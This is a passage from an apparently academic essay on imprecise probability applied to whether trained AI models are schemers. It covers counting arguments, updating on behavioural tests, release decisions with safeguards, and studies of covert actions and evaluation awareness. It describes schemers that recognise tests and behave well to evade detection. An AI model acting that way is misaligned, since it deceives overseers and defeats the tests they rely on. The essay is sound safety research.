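Evidence too thin to support 0.46 over 0.47 also seems too thin to support a lower limit of 0.09 over one of 0.08. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, develops this objection with an example by the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next thing will be toothpaste? No exact number seems right, but Carr asks why a range should run from 0.2 to 0.8 rather than from 0.2 to 0.80001.

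She considers the reply that several ranges are reasonable and you may adopt any of them. But a defender of exact credences can say the same about several exact numbers, which removes the case against exactness. Another reply is to require the full range from 0 to 1 unless you know the objective chances. We almost never know these, so almost every uncertain belief would have to be vacuous.

The third reply is that the edges of the range are vague. Carr thinks this is the most natural reply, but that it leads back to exact credences. To represent a vague edge, we would weight each probability function by how well it fits the evidence. Someone with exact credences can already have credences about which credences the evidence supports, and these would serve the same purpose, so we don't need the set. On Carr's view, you may have an exact credence that a model schemes and still be very unsure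 whether it is the right one. This also answers Joyce's question about the die. Your credences favour one bet, but you needn't be certain that someone who takes the other is making a mistake.

A defender can accept that the edges are vague and deny that weights are needed. When a surveyor maps a marsh whose ground gets wetter gradually, her boundary is arbitrary to within a few metres, but it still represents the marsh better than a dot would. Similarly, we may have reasons to take all four counts seriously, and to exclude a count based on the length of each goal's name in French, without having any reason to prefer one of the four. A range then requires a small arbitrary choice about which counts we have reason to include, while a single number requires a further choice that no reason supports.

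This is a good answer to the question about 0.08, but the endpoints can move much further than that. The figure of 0.09 assumes that scheming goals take 20 bits to describe. If they take 25, the fourth count gives about 0.003. If they take 15, it gives 0.76, and the lower end of the range becomes 0.25, from the count of four classes. The number of bits depends on the code, and a code with a short word for "as much as possible, for ever" would shorten the descriptions of many scheming goals.

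The number of goals also matters here. There are about a million strings of 20 bits. If a tenth of them described scheming goals, and there were still only 10 non-scheming goals, the fourth method would make a schemer about 91% likely despite the penalty for length.

The defender has to say which codes and which lists of goals are reasonable, and that choice can change the range substantially. People who agree on everything else could end up with a lower limit of 0.25 or 0.003.

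### Why not take the average?

The simplest way to get one number from the four is to average them, which gives 0.46. If each of the four counts has some merit, the average seems to use more of the available information than a range does.

But there are several ways to average. The midpoint of the range is 0.54, and averaging the logarithms of the odds, which many forecasters prefer, gives 0.57. If someone offered you an even-odds bet on scheming, you would refuse it using the ordinary average but accept it using either of the other two. To choose between them, you need a reason to weigh the counts one way rather than another, and if you had one you might not have needed to average. Giving the four counts equal weights because you can't choose between them applies the principle of indifference again, to methods of counting instead of goals. The answer then depends on how many methods you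 list. If you add a count of five classes, one of them schemers, the ordinary average drops to 0.41.

Averaging can also make claims dependent. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that two probability functions may both treat a pair of claims as independent while their average does not. Suppose that on each of the four counts, whether one model schemes has no bearing on whether a second does. The average gives each model a 0.46 probability of scheming. But it gives a 0.33 probability that both scheme, when independence would make it 0.21. Learning that the first model schemes would therefore raise the probability that the second does from 0.46 to 0.71.

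Defenders of exact credences may welcome this result. If the first model turns out to be a schemer, you have some reason to think that the counts favourable to scheming were better guides to training, and you ought to worry more about the second model. This makes sense if each count is a hypothesis about how often training produces schemers, because you could then have a credence in each hypothesis and average accordingly. It makes less sense if the counts are only different ways to describe our ignorance, and nobody supposes that SGD first chooses between "schemer" and "not a schemer" at random with equal probability.

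Carr proposes that we withhold judgment about which credences are rational, so she says her proposal shouldn't try to pick out the right number. It doesn't require equal weights either. This preserves the view that you may have an exact credence of 0.46, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether 0.46 is better than 0.57.

### When the range covers everything

If we keep several counts because no description of the possibilities deserves special treatment, it is hard to justify stopping at four. There are endless ways to divide up goals, just as there are endless powers of a cube's side. Bradley reports a proof that only the vacuous credal set, which contains every probability function, is coherent and stays the same however we relabel the possibilities.

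A vacuous credence is too permissive to be much use as an opinion about scheming. You are presumably more confident that a ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose than that a given model is a schemer. You can't be if your range for scheming runs from 0 to 1, because some of the functions in your set assign scheming a probability of 1. The range also stays the same whatever you learn about the number of possibilities. Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, argues that adding outcomes to a list should make us less confident in each outcome already on it, and presents this as a reason to prefer the principle of indifference to very wide ranges.

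Two of the four counts do respond to this kind of information. Suppose we discover another 990 goals of 10 bits that earn high reward without scheming, so that there are 1,000 of each kind. The count of individual goals falls from 0.99 to 0.5, and the count weighted by length falls from 0.09 to about 0.001. The two counts of classes don't change, so the range is now about 0.001 to 0.5.

A vacuous credence also makes it very hard to learn from experience, a problem known as belief inertia. Benétreau-Dupin, citing the philosopher Susanna Rinard, notes that the set of probability functions includes some that almost no amount of evidence would shift. On some others, as Bradley says, seeing a coin land heads makes you nearly certain that it will land tails next time.

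Bradley doesn't regard this as a fault in vacuous credences. He thinks they are the right response to complete ignorance, and that someone who knows nothing about how claims are related has no basis for learning. But we are almost never that ignorant. We know that coin tosses resemble each other and that SGD selects for behaviour that earns reward. Statisticians who work with ranges therefore usually prefer what they call near-ignorance, where the range is wide but stops short of 0 and 1.

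Near-ignorance still has to be neutral to express a lack of opinion. According to Benétreau-Dupin, for every function in the set that gives a claim some credence, another function should give the same credence to its negation. The four counts fail this test. One of them makes a schemer 99% likely, so another would have to put the probability at 1%, but the lowest is 9%. The range therefore leans towards scheming because of which counts the example happens to include. A critic of counting who adopted it as a neutral starting point would unintentionally concede that lean.

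### A lower limit for scheming

Carlsmith's hazy counting argument concludes that scheming should get substantial weight. Readers usually take this as a rough estimate of a probability, but it could instead be a claim about the lower probability alone, meaning that every reasonable probability function assigns scheming a probability of at least, say, 5%. On this reading, the argument needs no best guess or upper limit, which fits Carlsmith's description of it as a move towards agnosticism.

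A lower limit of 5% also becomes harder to support by counting. Finding a reasonable way to count that makes schemers 99% likely raises the upper probability but not the lower one. The lower probability depends on the reasonable count that is least favourable to schemers, however many others are more favourable. So the argument that there are lots of ways to end up a schemer can't establish a lower limit of 5% unless we also have a reason to exclude probability functions such as the one that gives schemers 0.003.

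We might exclude them for being overconfident. A probability of 0.003 for scheming means odds of more than 300 to 1 against it, and it seems unreasonable to be so sure about a training process we hardly understand. But we can't apply this rule to every possibility. Each function's probabilities for incompatible possibilities add up to at most 1, so at most 20 such possibilities can have a lower limit of 5%, and we have 1,010 goals. If scheming has such a limit, that is because "the model is a schemer" belongs on a short list of possibilities worth taking seriously, while "the model wants paperclips on Earth" doesn't.

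Carlsmith's four classes suggest why scheming might belong on the short list. Each class is a different explanation of why a model earns high reward, and there don't seem to be many basic explanations. The model may like the task, something that goes with the task, or the reward itself, or, if it is a schemer, it may expect the reward to be useful later. We can invent others, such as wanting the developers to get a raise, but that one requires a single peculiar goal, whereas a great many goals could make a model seek power. On this reading, the number of goals helps to put scheming on the short list but doesn't determine its share of the probability.

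A lower limit obtained this way must be fairly low. The argument assumes that scheming is a good strategy for the model, and we should allow that it may not be. If the lower probability of that assumption is 0.2, and every reasonable probability function gives schemers a probability of at least 0.25 when the assumption holds, the lower limit is 0.05. We can't raise it much by adding Carlsmith's more specific stories about training, since by his own account many of them rely on the counting argument.

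The limit also holds only while we lack evidence about how likely scheming is. Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1% is well below it, and on this reading the hazy argument excludes such a figure only if the figure is based on a lack of evidence alone. If their claims about inductive bias hold up, functions that assign scheming a very low probability become reasonable again. Without such evidence, a critic who wants a lower limit near zero would have to show that high reward has far more basic explanations than Carlsmith's four, or that scheming shouldn't count as one.

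## Testing a model when the starting range is wide

Developers usually look for evidence about scheming by giving a model chances to misbehave and seeing what it does. Someone whose credence in scheming is a range then conditionalises every probability function in their credal set on the result.

### Passing one test, and passing four

Counting the same goals in four ways gave a range of 0.09 to 0.99 for the probability of scheming. Suppose that non-schemers always pass a certain test and schemers pass it 90% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds of scheming (the probability of scheming divided by the probability of not scheming) by the schemers' pass rate divided by the non-schemers' pass rate, which is 0.9. A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which fall to about 89 to 1, or a probability of 0.989. At the other end of the range, 0.09 falls to about 0.08, so a pass barely changes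 the range.

If schemers pass only 10% of the time, a pass divides the odds of scheming by ten, and the range becomes about 0.01 to 0.91. If the model passes four such tests, and a schemer's results are independent across tests, the upper end falls to about 0.01.

| Evidence | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| One pass, where schemers pass 90% of the time | 0.08 | 0.989 |
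| One pass, where schemers pass 10% of the time | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Four independent passes, where schemers pass each 10% of the time | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

It would take 88 independent passes on the weaker test to bring the upper end down to 0.01.

After four passes, the odds at the upper end of the range are still about 1,000 times the odds at the lower end, because each pass multiplies both by the same number. The range looks narrow only because both probabilities are now small. A developer who would accept a 2% risk of scheming no longer needs to narrow the range, but one who would accept only a 0.1% risk does, because the probability might be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

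The four tests may also not be independent. Suppose one schemer in ten recognises every test of this kind and passes them all, while the other nine always fail. Schemers as a group then pass a single test 10% of the time, as before, and the first pass lowers the upper end to 0.91. But any schemer that passes the first test will pass all the others too, so the upper end stays at 0.91 even after a hundred passes.

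### How strongly does a pass count?

These calculations assume that we know how often schemers pass. Researchers can't measure this directly, because they have no sample of known schemers from ordinary training. They can measure how often models misbehave in tests and how well they recognise tests.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They used covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a proxy for scheming. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against covert action before responding. They tested both models before and after this training on 26 evaluations, which included more than 180 environments and differed substantially from the training tasks. The rate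 of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The models' written reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that its absence made them more common. They could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

Another 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by Needham and colleagues, measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. The models classified 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

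Neither study shows that the models were schemers. A model may take a covert action because it is trying too hard to finish a task, and a model with no plans for power may notice that a situation looks artificial. But both studies affect how much a pass should count. A schemer has a reason to behave well whenever it recognises a test, so the better models are at recognising tests, the closer a schemer's pass rate is likely to be to a non-schemer's. If a schemer recognised and passed 80% of tests and failed half of the rest, it would pass 90% of the time, as in the weak test in the table.

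The fall from 13% to 0.4% therefore doesn't justify dividing the odds of scheming by about 30. The training may have removed whatever motives the models had for acting covertly, or it may have taught them to avoid covert actions in situations that look like tests. Either could produce the lower rate, but only the first would make scheming much less likely.

A failed test isn't proof of scheming either. If schemers take covert actions in 20% of tests and other models do so in 10%, one covert action doubles the odds of scheming, and the range from 0.09 to 0.99 becomes about 0.17 to 0.995. A pass on the same test lowers the odds by only about 11%.

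A person who uses ranges may also want a range for the schemers' pass rate. Suppose it could be anything from 10% to 90%, and the credal set combines every such rate with every starting probability from 0.09 to 0.99. After one pass, the range for scheming widens to about 0.01 to 0.989. Every function in the set now assigns scheming a lower probability than before, but some have moved much further than others. The pass is therefore still evidence against scheming, which someone looking only at the width of the range would miss.

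### Ranges that never narrow

Suppose instead that you begin with a vacuous credence, and the model passes the test that schemers pass only 10% of the time. A function that started at 0.99 falls to 0.91, but one that started at 0.999 falls only to 0.99. For any number between 0 and 1, some function ends up there, so the range is still 0 to 1 no matter how many times the model passes.

This is belief inertia. It can look as though you have learned nothing, even though every function that started with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 now assigns a lower probability to the model being a schemer.

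James Joyce accepts belief inertia for a coin whose bias is completely unknown, for much the same reasons as Bradley. Vallinder replies in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is far too common to accept.

Excluding the most extreme starting values works when the question is whether one particular model schemes, as the range from 0.09 to 0.99 showed, but not when the question is how often a training method produces schemers. Suppose every function starts with an expected share of schemers between 0.1 and 0.9, and we then find no schemers in 50 runs. The set could contain a function that starts at 0.895 and gives this value as much weight as 8,900 earlier runs. Fifty clean runs lower it only to 0.89. Vallinder proves that for any record of runs and any value between the original limits, there is a function that changes slowly enough to end at that value. Each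 function would approach the true share given enough runs, but there is always a slower one that has hardly moved.

Vallinder's broader argument is aimed at people who adopt ranges because they don't want their beliefs to go beyond their evidence. They think the credal set should contain exactly the functions that are compatible with the evidence. He asks what the set should contain before you have any evidence. It is hard to see what it could exclude. If you know that an event has a chance of 0.3, you should have a credence of 0.3 in it, but this rule doesn't tell you how likely the chance is to be 0.3. A coin's symmetry suggests that it is fair only if you already know that its shape matters and the time of day doesn't. You could defer to an expert, but you would first need to know who the experts are.

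So almost every claim that isn't settled by logic begins with a range from 0 to 1. Conditionalisation leaves that range unchanged until your evidence logically entails the claim or its negation. Vallinder calls this global belief inertia. If he is right, no number of passes could narrow the range for scheming, because a series of passes never entails that a model isn't a schemer. Even the claim that schemers pass only 10% of the time would have a range from 0 to 1, so we couldn't begin the calculations above.

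One solution is to change the updating rule so that we also discard functions that gave the evidence too low a probability. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. A function that starts at 0.99 assigns a probability of only 0.11 to a pass on the stronger test, so we discard it. The highest remaining function starts at about 0.89, and after one pass the upper end of the range is 0.44 instead of 0.91.

But the cut-off is arbitrary, and the result can depend on how the evidence arrives. We keep a function that starts at 0.85 if we learn of four passes one at a time, because it never gives the next pass a probability below 0.2. If we learn of all four together, we discard it, because it gave the whole series a probability of only 0.15. Vallinder also notes that the rule could leave us with no functions.

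Vallinder prefers either to let people largely choose their own starting ranges, or to attach weights to the functions and adjust them as evidence comes in. Both options create a problem for a critic of counting arguments. If the critic objects to Carlsmith that any single number goes beyond the evidence, then a range that can respond to new evidence goes beyond it too. The critic can still say, as Vallinder allows, that a range goes less far beyond the evidence than a single number does.

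### No schemers in fifty models

Bradley thinks the way to avoid belief inertia is to exclude stubborn credence functions rather than extreme ones. Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model does this by limiting how much weight a starting opinion can have.

Suppose we examine n models and find that k of them are schemers. In Walley's model, each probability function has a prior that carries as much weight as s imaginary earlier cases. The functions differ in the share t of these cases that were schemers, and together they cover every share between 0 and 1. For a given t, the probability that the next model is a schemer is (k + st)/(n + s). Across all the functions, this probability ranges from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

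Before we examine any models, the range is 0 to 1. With s = 2 and no schemers in 50 models, the range is 0 to 2/52, or about 0.038. If one of the 50 had been a schemer, the range would be about 0.019 to 0.058. As we examine more models, the range narrows toward the true share of schemers.

Learning is possible here because the starting credence is vacuous about whether the next model schemes, but not about every question. For example, with s = 2, the upper probability that exactly one of the next two models schemes is 1/3, whereas a completely vacuous credence would put it at 1. Walley's model assumes that the AI models resemble each other, so it excludes probability functions that make the next model almost certain to be a schemer after one is found clean.

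It also solves much of the problem that the cube factory posed for exact credences. The range for schemers stays the same whether we put all the other models in one class or divide them into three. A defender of ranges can therefore ignore the number of classes and still learn from experience.

The defender still has to choose s. Walley's model is often used with s = 2, but Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) found in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* that this can be a poor choice when a dangerous event has never happened. Their example was a system with four redundant components and 36 recorded failures, of which 35 involved one component and one involved two. Before looking at the record, an analyst thought that at most 0.5% of failures would involve all four components. With s = 2, the record cut this upper limit to less than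 0.03%. Troffaes and colleagues thought 36 failures were far too few to justify such a large drop.

They suggest choosing s by asking how many harmless cases it should take to halve the upper probability of the harmful kind, since that number equals s. With s = 2, two clean models lower the upper probability of scheming from 1 to 0.5, which seems hasty. If we want to see ten clean models before halving it, we should set s = 10, and the range after 50 clean models is 0 to 0.17. If we want to see 50, the upper probability after those 50 models is still 0.5.

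Troffaes and colleagues also allow s itself to have a range, so that bad news can count for more than good news. Suppose our range for the share of schemers starts at 0 to 0.1, and s can be anything from 1 to 10. If the first model we examine is clean, the upper end falls only to 0.09. If it is a schemer, the upper end jumps to 0.55. This may suit a developer who thinks one confirmed schemer would reveal a serious mistake about the training method.

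Clinton Castro and Casey Hart object that excluding stubborn functions is arbitrary for someone who wants the evidence alone to determine the range. Bradley replies that s can reflect how willing a person is to risk being wrong, and that rationality needn't require everyone to take the same risk. This is reasonable, but it means two developers with the same 50 clean models can have upper probabilities of 0.038 and 0.5 without either making a mistake.

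### Can we tell that a model is clean?

The range from 0 to 0.038 assumes that we know none of the 50 models was a schemer. In practice we would know only that they had passed our tests.

Someone with a single exact credence can often ignore a very small rate of error, but Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) proved in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that someone using Walley's model cannot. In their example of a medical test, if a sick person has any chance of testing negative, however small, the upper probability that the next person is sick stays at 1 no matter how many people test negative.

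The same applies to schemers. If a schemer has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, the upper end of the range after 50 passes is 1. The credal set includes functions that make it almost certain that nearly every model schemes. On the most extreme of these, the test is more likely to have missed 50 schemers in a row than to have passed even one clean model. Piatti and colleagues conclude that people who want to learn from imperfect tests must start with stronger opinions than Walley's model requires.

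The starting opinions needn't be very strong if the test is good. Suppose we keep s = 2 but exclude functions that start above 0.99. If schemers pass 10% of the time and the tests' errors are independent, 50 passes bring the upper end down to about 0.04, nearly as low as with perfect detection. If schemers pass 90% of the time, the upper end is still about 0.88, and most of that comes from the starting opinion.

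The calculation also assumes that the 50 models are comparable to the next one, which may not be true. By Carlsmith's definition, a model that doesn't know it is in training can't scheme, so a clean record among such models is little evidence about a more capable successor that does know. The 50 models may not be separate cases either. If they are five versions each of ten models, and versions of the same model always agree about scheming, we have only ten observations. With s = 2 and perfect detection, the upper end is then 0.17 instead of 0.038.

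These problems are much less serious for someone checking machine parts, because a cracked bolt doesn't try to pass inspection and each bolt is usually much like the last. We have reason to doubt both assumptions when testing for scheming, because schemers try to pass and a new model's greater capability may make scheming possible.

### When learning widens the range

New information can also make a precise credence imprecise. This is called dilation, and the philosopher Roger White illustrates it with a coin.

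You know nothing about some claim, so your credence in it runs from 0 to 1, but I know whether it is true. I paint over the markings on a fair coin, then write whichever is true, the claim or its negation, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. You can read what I wrote but can't tell which side is heads. Then I toss the coin.

Before you look, your credence in heads is exactly 0.5. Suppose the coin lands with the claim facing up. It has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your credence in heads must now match your credence in the claim, which runs from 0 to 1. The same spread would have occurred if the negation had landed facing up.

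White thinks this shows that something is wrong with imprecise credences. You know nothing about the claim, so seeing it on the coin seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. And if you know that your credence in heads will run from 0 to 1 whichever side you see, it seems you should already have that credence before you look.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that what you see is irrelevant only if your credence in the claim is exactly 0.5. If you were nearly sure the claim was true, seeing it would make you nearly sure of heads. The case is like asking someone how a coin landed when you know they either always lie or always tell the truth, but have no idea which. After they answer "heads", it doesn't seem so strange to be less settled than before.

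The two possible results also leave you in different states, even though the range for heads is the same after either one. A function that gives the claim a probability of 0.9 will give heads a probability of 0.9 if the claim lands facing up and 0.1 if the negation does. These average to 0.5, the probability it gave heads before the toss, and the other functions' probabilities average to 0.5 in the same way. This answers part of White's objection, but you still know in advance that you will lose your precise opinion about heads.

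Most tests for scheming don't dilate the credence that a model schemes. If everyone agrees that schemers are less likely to pass, a pass lowers the probability on every credence function and a failure raises it. Dilation becomes possible when we don't know whether a result is evidence for or against scheming. Suppose a model remarks during a test that it may be under evaluation. The remark could be a sign of candour, or that the model understands its situation well enough to scheme.

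Suppose every function starts with a 0.3 probability of scheming. On some functions, 40% of schemers and 20% of other models would make the remark, while on others the figures are reversed. If the model makes the remark, the probability of scheming is 0.46 on the first set and 0.18 on the second. If it doesn't, the probabilities are 0.24 and 0.36, so the credence becomes less precise either way.

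### Is free evidence ever unwelcome?

The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that someone with exact credences who maximises expected value never expects to make worse decisions by looking at free evidence first. Because of dilation, this result may not hold for someone whose credences are ranges.

Suppose you can pay 40 for a ticket that pays 100 if White's coin landed heads. Before you look at the coin, the ticket's expected value is 10 on every function, so you should buy it. After you look, its expected value runs from −40 to 60. If you follow the worst-case rule, which favours the option whose lowest expected value is highest, you will refuse the ticket and get nothing. You can predict this before you look, so it seems you should be willing to pay up to 10 to avoid seeing the coin. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discuss cases of this kind in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*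 (2008).

Good's result still holds for each function taken separately, so looking does no harm if you then act on that function alone. With a function that gives the claim on the coin a probability of 0.9, you would buy the ticket after seeing the claim and refuse it after seeing the negation. The expected value of looking would be 25, compared with 10 for buying without looking. With a function that gives the claim a probability of 0.5, you would buy the ticket either way, and looking would make no difference. The loss arises because you act on the whole set, and the worst-case rule then leads you to refuse a ticket you wanted before you looked.

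According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Seamus Branden Bradley and Katie Steele argue that imprecise credences can preserve part of Good's result. A defender can also say that the decision rule causes the problem, rather than the credences. A less cautious rule might allow you either to buy the ticket after looking or to refuse it.

You could avoid the loss by deciding before you look that you will buy the ticket whatever you see. This plan has an expected value of 10 on every function, the same as buying the ticket without looking. Similarly, before running a test, a developer could decide how to respond to each possible result. But the plan only works if you stick to it, and once you have seen the coin, following the worst-case rule means refusing the ticket.

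## One release decision under different decision rules

An option may have the highest expected value under some probability functions in a credal set but not under others. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing in such cases, and two people with the same credal set can make opposite choices if they follow different rules.

Suppose a developer has trained a capable model and doesn't know whether it is a schemer. The developer can release it fully, release it with safeguards (such as monitoring and limits on what it may do), or not release it. The table gives invented values for the outcomes.

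| Option | Value if the model is not a schemer | Value if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −100 |
| Release with safeguards | 6 | −20 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

The −100 is an average over everything a schemer might do after a full release, including nothing. The safeguards reduce an honest model's usefulness by 4, but they prevent four-fifths of the harm from a schemer.

### The thresholds

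If p is the probability that the model is a schemer, full release has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. Release with safeguards has an expected value of 6 − 26p, and no release is always worth 0.

Full release and safeguards are equally good when 10 − 110p = 6 − 26p, so p is 4/84, or about 0.048. Safeguards and no release are equally good when p is 6/26, or about 0.231. Full release is therefore best below about 0.048, safeguards are best from there to about 0.231, and no release is best above that.

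Each threshold depends on how much the riskier option gains if the model is honest and how much it loses if the model is a schemer. Dropping the safeguards gains 4 or loses 80, so its threshold is 4/(4 + 80).

If the developer used Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.001, full release would be worth 9.89 and safeguards 5.97, so it should release the model fully. With Carlsmith's 0.25, full release is worth −17.5 and safeguards −0.5, so it should not release the model, though safeguards are nearly as good. Safeguards are the best option for most credences between these two figures, but not for either figure itself.

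### One range, several choices

Now suppose that the developer's credence runs from 0.01 to 0.30. This range crosses both thresholds.

The worst-case rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Both kinds of release have their lowest expected value at a credence of 0.30, where full release is worth −23 and release with safeguards is worth −1.8. Withholding the model has an expected value of 0, so a developer following this rule withholds it. The lower end of the developer's range makes no difference in this example, so someone with a range from 0.29 to 0.30, or an exact credence of 0.30, would also withhold the model.

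Minimax regret, which grew out of a proposal by the statistician Leonard Savage, does take the lower end into account. An option's regret under a probability function is how far its expected value falls short of the best option's. The developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. At the lower end, 0.01, full release is best, and safeguards fall short by 3.16. At the upper end, 0.30, no release is best, and safeguards fall short by 1.8. The largest regret for safeguards is therefore 3.16, compared with 8.9 for no release and 23 for full release, so the developer chooses safeguards.

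The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested choosing the option with the highest weighted average of its best and worst cases. For credal sets, these are the option's highest and lowest expected values. With equal weights, safeguards again score highest.

| Option | Expected value at 0.01 | Expected value at 0.30 | Largest regret | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 8.9 | −23 | 23 | −7.05 |
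| Release with safeguards | 5.74 | −1.8 | 3.16 | 1.97 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 8.9 | 0 |

The developer chooses the weights in the Hurwicz rule according to how optimistic it wants to be. Safeguards rank first here for any weight on the best case between about 24% and 87%, so the developer doesn't need to settle on an exact weight. But when there are only two possibilities, equal weights always give the same answer as an exact credence at the midpoint of the range, which is 0.155 here. A developer that rejected exact credences as unjustified would have to explain why it was acting as if it had one.

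Minimax regret is weak in a different way, because adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the developer could also run an investigation with a value of −20 if the model is honest and 75 if it exposes a schemer. If the probability of scheming is 0.30, the investigation has an expected value of 8.5, which raises the regret for safeguards from 1.8 to 10.3. The largest regret for no release is still 8.9, so the developer now withholds the model. It doesn't run the investigation either, because the regret for that would be almost 28 at a probability of 0.01.

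Maximality forbids an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected value under every function in the credal set. Safeguards are better than no release at 0.01 and better than full release at 0.30. Full release is better than both alternatives at 0.01, and no release is better than both at 0.30. Maximality therefore permits all three options, which reflects the disagreement between the functions but doesn't help a developer that has to choose one.

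### A safeguard that is never best

Engineers now propose a lighter safeguard, worth 7.4 if the model is honest and −52.6 if it is a schemer. If p is the probability that the model is a schemer, the safeguard's expected value is 7.4 − 60p.

The lighter safeguard is better than full release only when the probability of scheming is above 0.052, and better than the original safeguards only when that probability is below about 0.041. At every probability, therefore, at least one of the other options is better than the lighter safeguard. But no single option is better than it across the whole range from 0.01 to 0.30, so maximality permits it.

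E-admissibility is a stricter rule that permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one function in the set. It still permits full release, the original safeguards and no release, but it forbids the lighter safeguard.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives a reason to prefer this stricter rule. Suppose the developer chose at random, with a 40% chance of full release and a 60% chance of release with the original safeguards. This lottery is worth 7.6 on average if the model is honest and −52 if it is a schemer, so it is better than the lighter safeguard in both cases. No lottery can be better in both cases than an option that is best under some credence function. The argument has less force if the developer has good reasons not to decide a release by lottery.

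The worst-case rule can even require an option that E-admissibility forbids. In Troffaes's example, the probability that a coin lands heads is between 28% and 70%, and one of six options pays 2.35 whether it lands heads or tails. The worst-case rule selects this option, although under every probability in the range some other option has a higher expected value. A lottery between two of the other options would pay 2.4 on average whichever way the coin landed.

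But E-admissibility gives a strange result if the credal set has gaps. Suppose the developer consults two experts, whose credences are 0.01 and 0.30, and includes no credences in between. The first expert favours full release and the second favours no release. Neither thinks the original safeguards are best, so E-admissibility permits only full release or no release. Yet the safeguards are a sensible compromise, since each expert thinks they fall short of the best option by at most slightly more than 3. Adding every mixture of the two experts' credences to the set would make the safeguards permissible again.

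### When the rules agree

If the range is 0.06 to 0.20 instead, it lies entirely between the two thresholds. Safeguards are worth 4.44 at the lower end, where full release is worth 3.4, and 0.8 at the upper end, where full release is worth −12. Since safeguards are best at every probability in the range, the developer should choose them under the worst-case rule, minimax regret, the Hurwicz rule with any weights, maximality and E-admissibility. Anyone with an exact credence in this range would choose them too.

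In this case the developer doesn't need to know whether rational credences are exact. Imprecision can affect the choice only if the range crosses a threshold, and even then it may not. For example, a range from 0.01 to 0.20 crosses the lower threshold, but the developer would still choose safeguards under the worst-case rule, minimax regret or the equal-weight Hurwicz rule.

Interval dominance is an exception because it forbids an option only if that option's highest expected value is below another option's lowest. Full release is worth 3.4 at 0.06, which is more than safeguards are worth at 0.20, so interval dominance permits full release even with the narrow range. That comparison isn't a good reason to consider full release, because it uses a different probability for each option. Troffaes considers interval dominance useful for quickly eliminating some options before applying a stricter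 rule.

The thresholds also help show when a test is worth running. Suppose the range is the original 0.01 to 0.30 and non-schemers always pass the test. If schemers pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the upper end only to about 0.28, and none of the choices change. If schemers pass 10% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 0.041. The whole range is then below the first threshold, so all the rules except interval dominance require full release.

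### When a small probability is enough

Some people worry that a schemer could do far more damage than −100 represents. Suppose we multiply the harm by 100, to 10,000 for a full release and 2,000 for a release with safeguards, and leave the benefits unchanged. The thresholds then fall to about 0.0005 and 0.003.

A developer that accepts Belrose and Pope's 0.001 probability of scheming should now use safeguards, because their expected value is about 4, while that of full release is about −0.01. The size of the harm is enough to justify precaution here, without imprecise credences or a cautious decision rule.

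The range becomes important again for a model that has already done well in tests. In the earlier example, four passes on a strong test left a range from 0.00001 to 0.01. That range was low enough to justify full release with the original values, but with the greater harm it crosses both thresholds, and release with safeguards is worth about −14 at the upper end. The developer would withhold the model under the worst-case rule, minimax regret and the equal-weight Hurwicz rule. If further tests lowered the upper probability to 0.001, the worst-case rule would allow release with safeguards, but full release would require an upper probability below about 0.0005.

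No upper probability is low enough to justify full release in every case. If dropping the safeguards gains 4 units of value but could cause 4 million units of extra harm, a probability of one in a million is enough to justify keeping them. The calculation is then only as reliable as the estimates of harm, and people may disagree about those much more than about the probability of scheming.

The worst-case rule favours no release only when that option has the best worst case, so its recommendation also depends on giving no release a value of 0. If the harms were as originally stated but withholding the model had a certain value of −2, perhaps because people would miss out on useful medical research, the rule would lead to a different choice. With the range from 0.01 to 0.30, a developer following it would choose safeguards, whose lowest expected value is −1.8.

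### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known reason to depart from expected value with exact credences comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which described choices that many reasonable people make deliberately and that don't fit any assignment of probabilities.

In one version, two urns each contain 100 balls, all red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour. You know nothing about the mixture in urn B. You win 100 dollars if you correctly predict the colour of a ball drawn at random.

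Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. If they preferred to bet on black from A because they thought black was less than 50% likely from B, they would have to think red was more than 50% likely from B. They should then prefer to bet on red from B than from A, but they don't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version with one urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Savage's axioms rule out this pair of preferences, since adding the same prize for yellow to both bets shouldn't affect which is better. In terms of probabilities, the first preference requires red to be more likely than blue, and the second requires the reverse.

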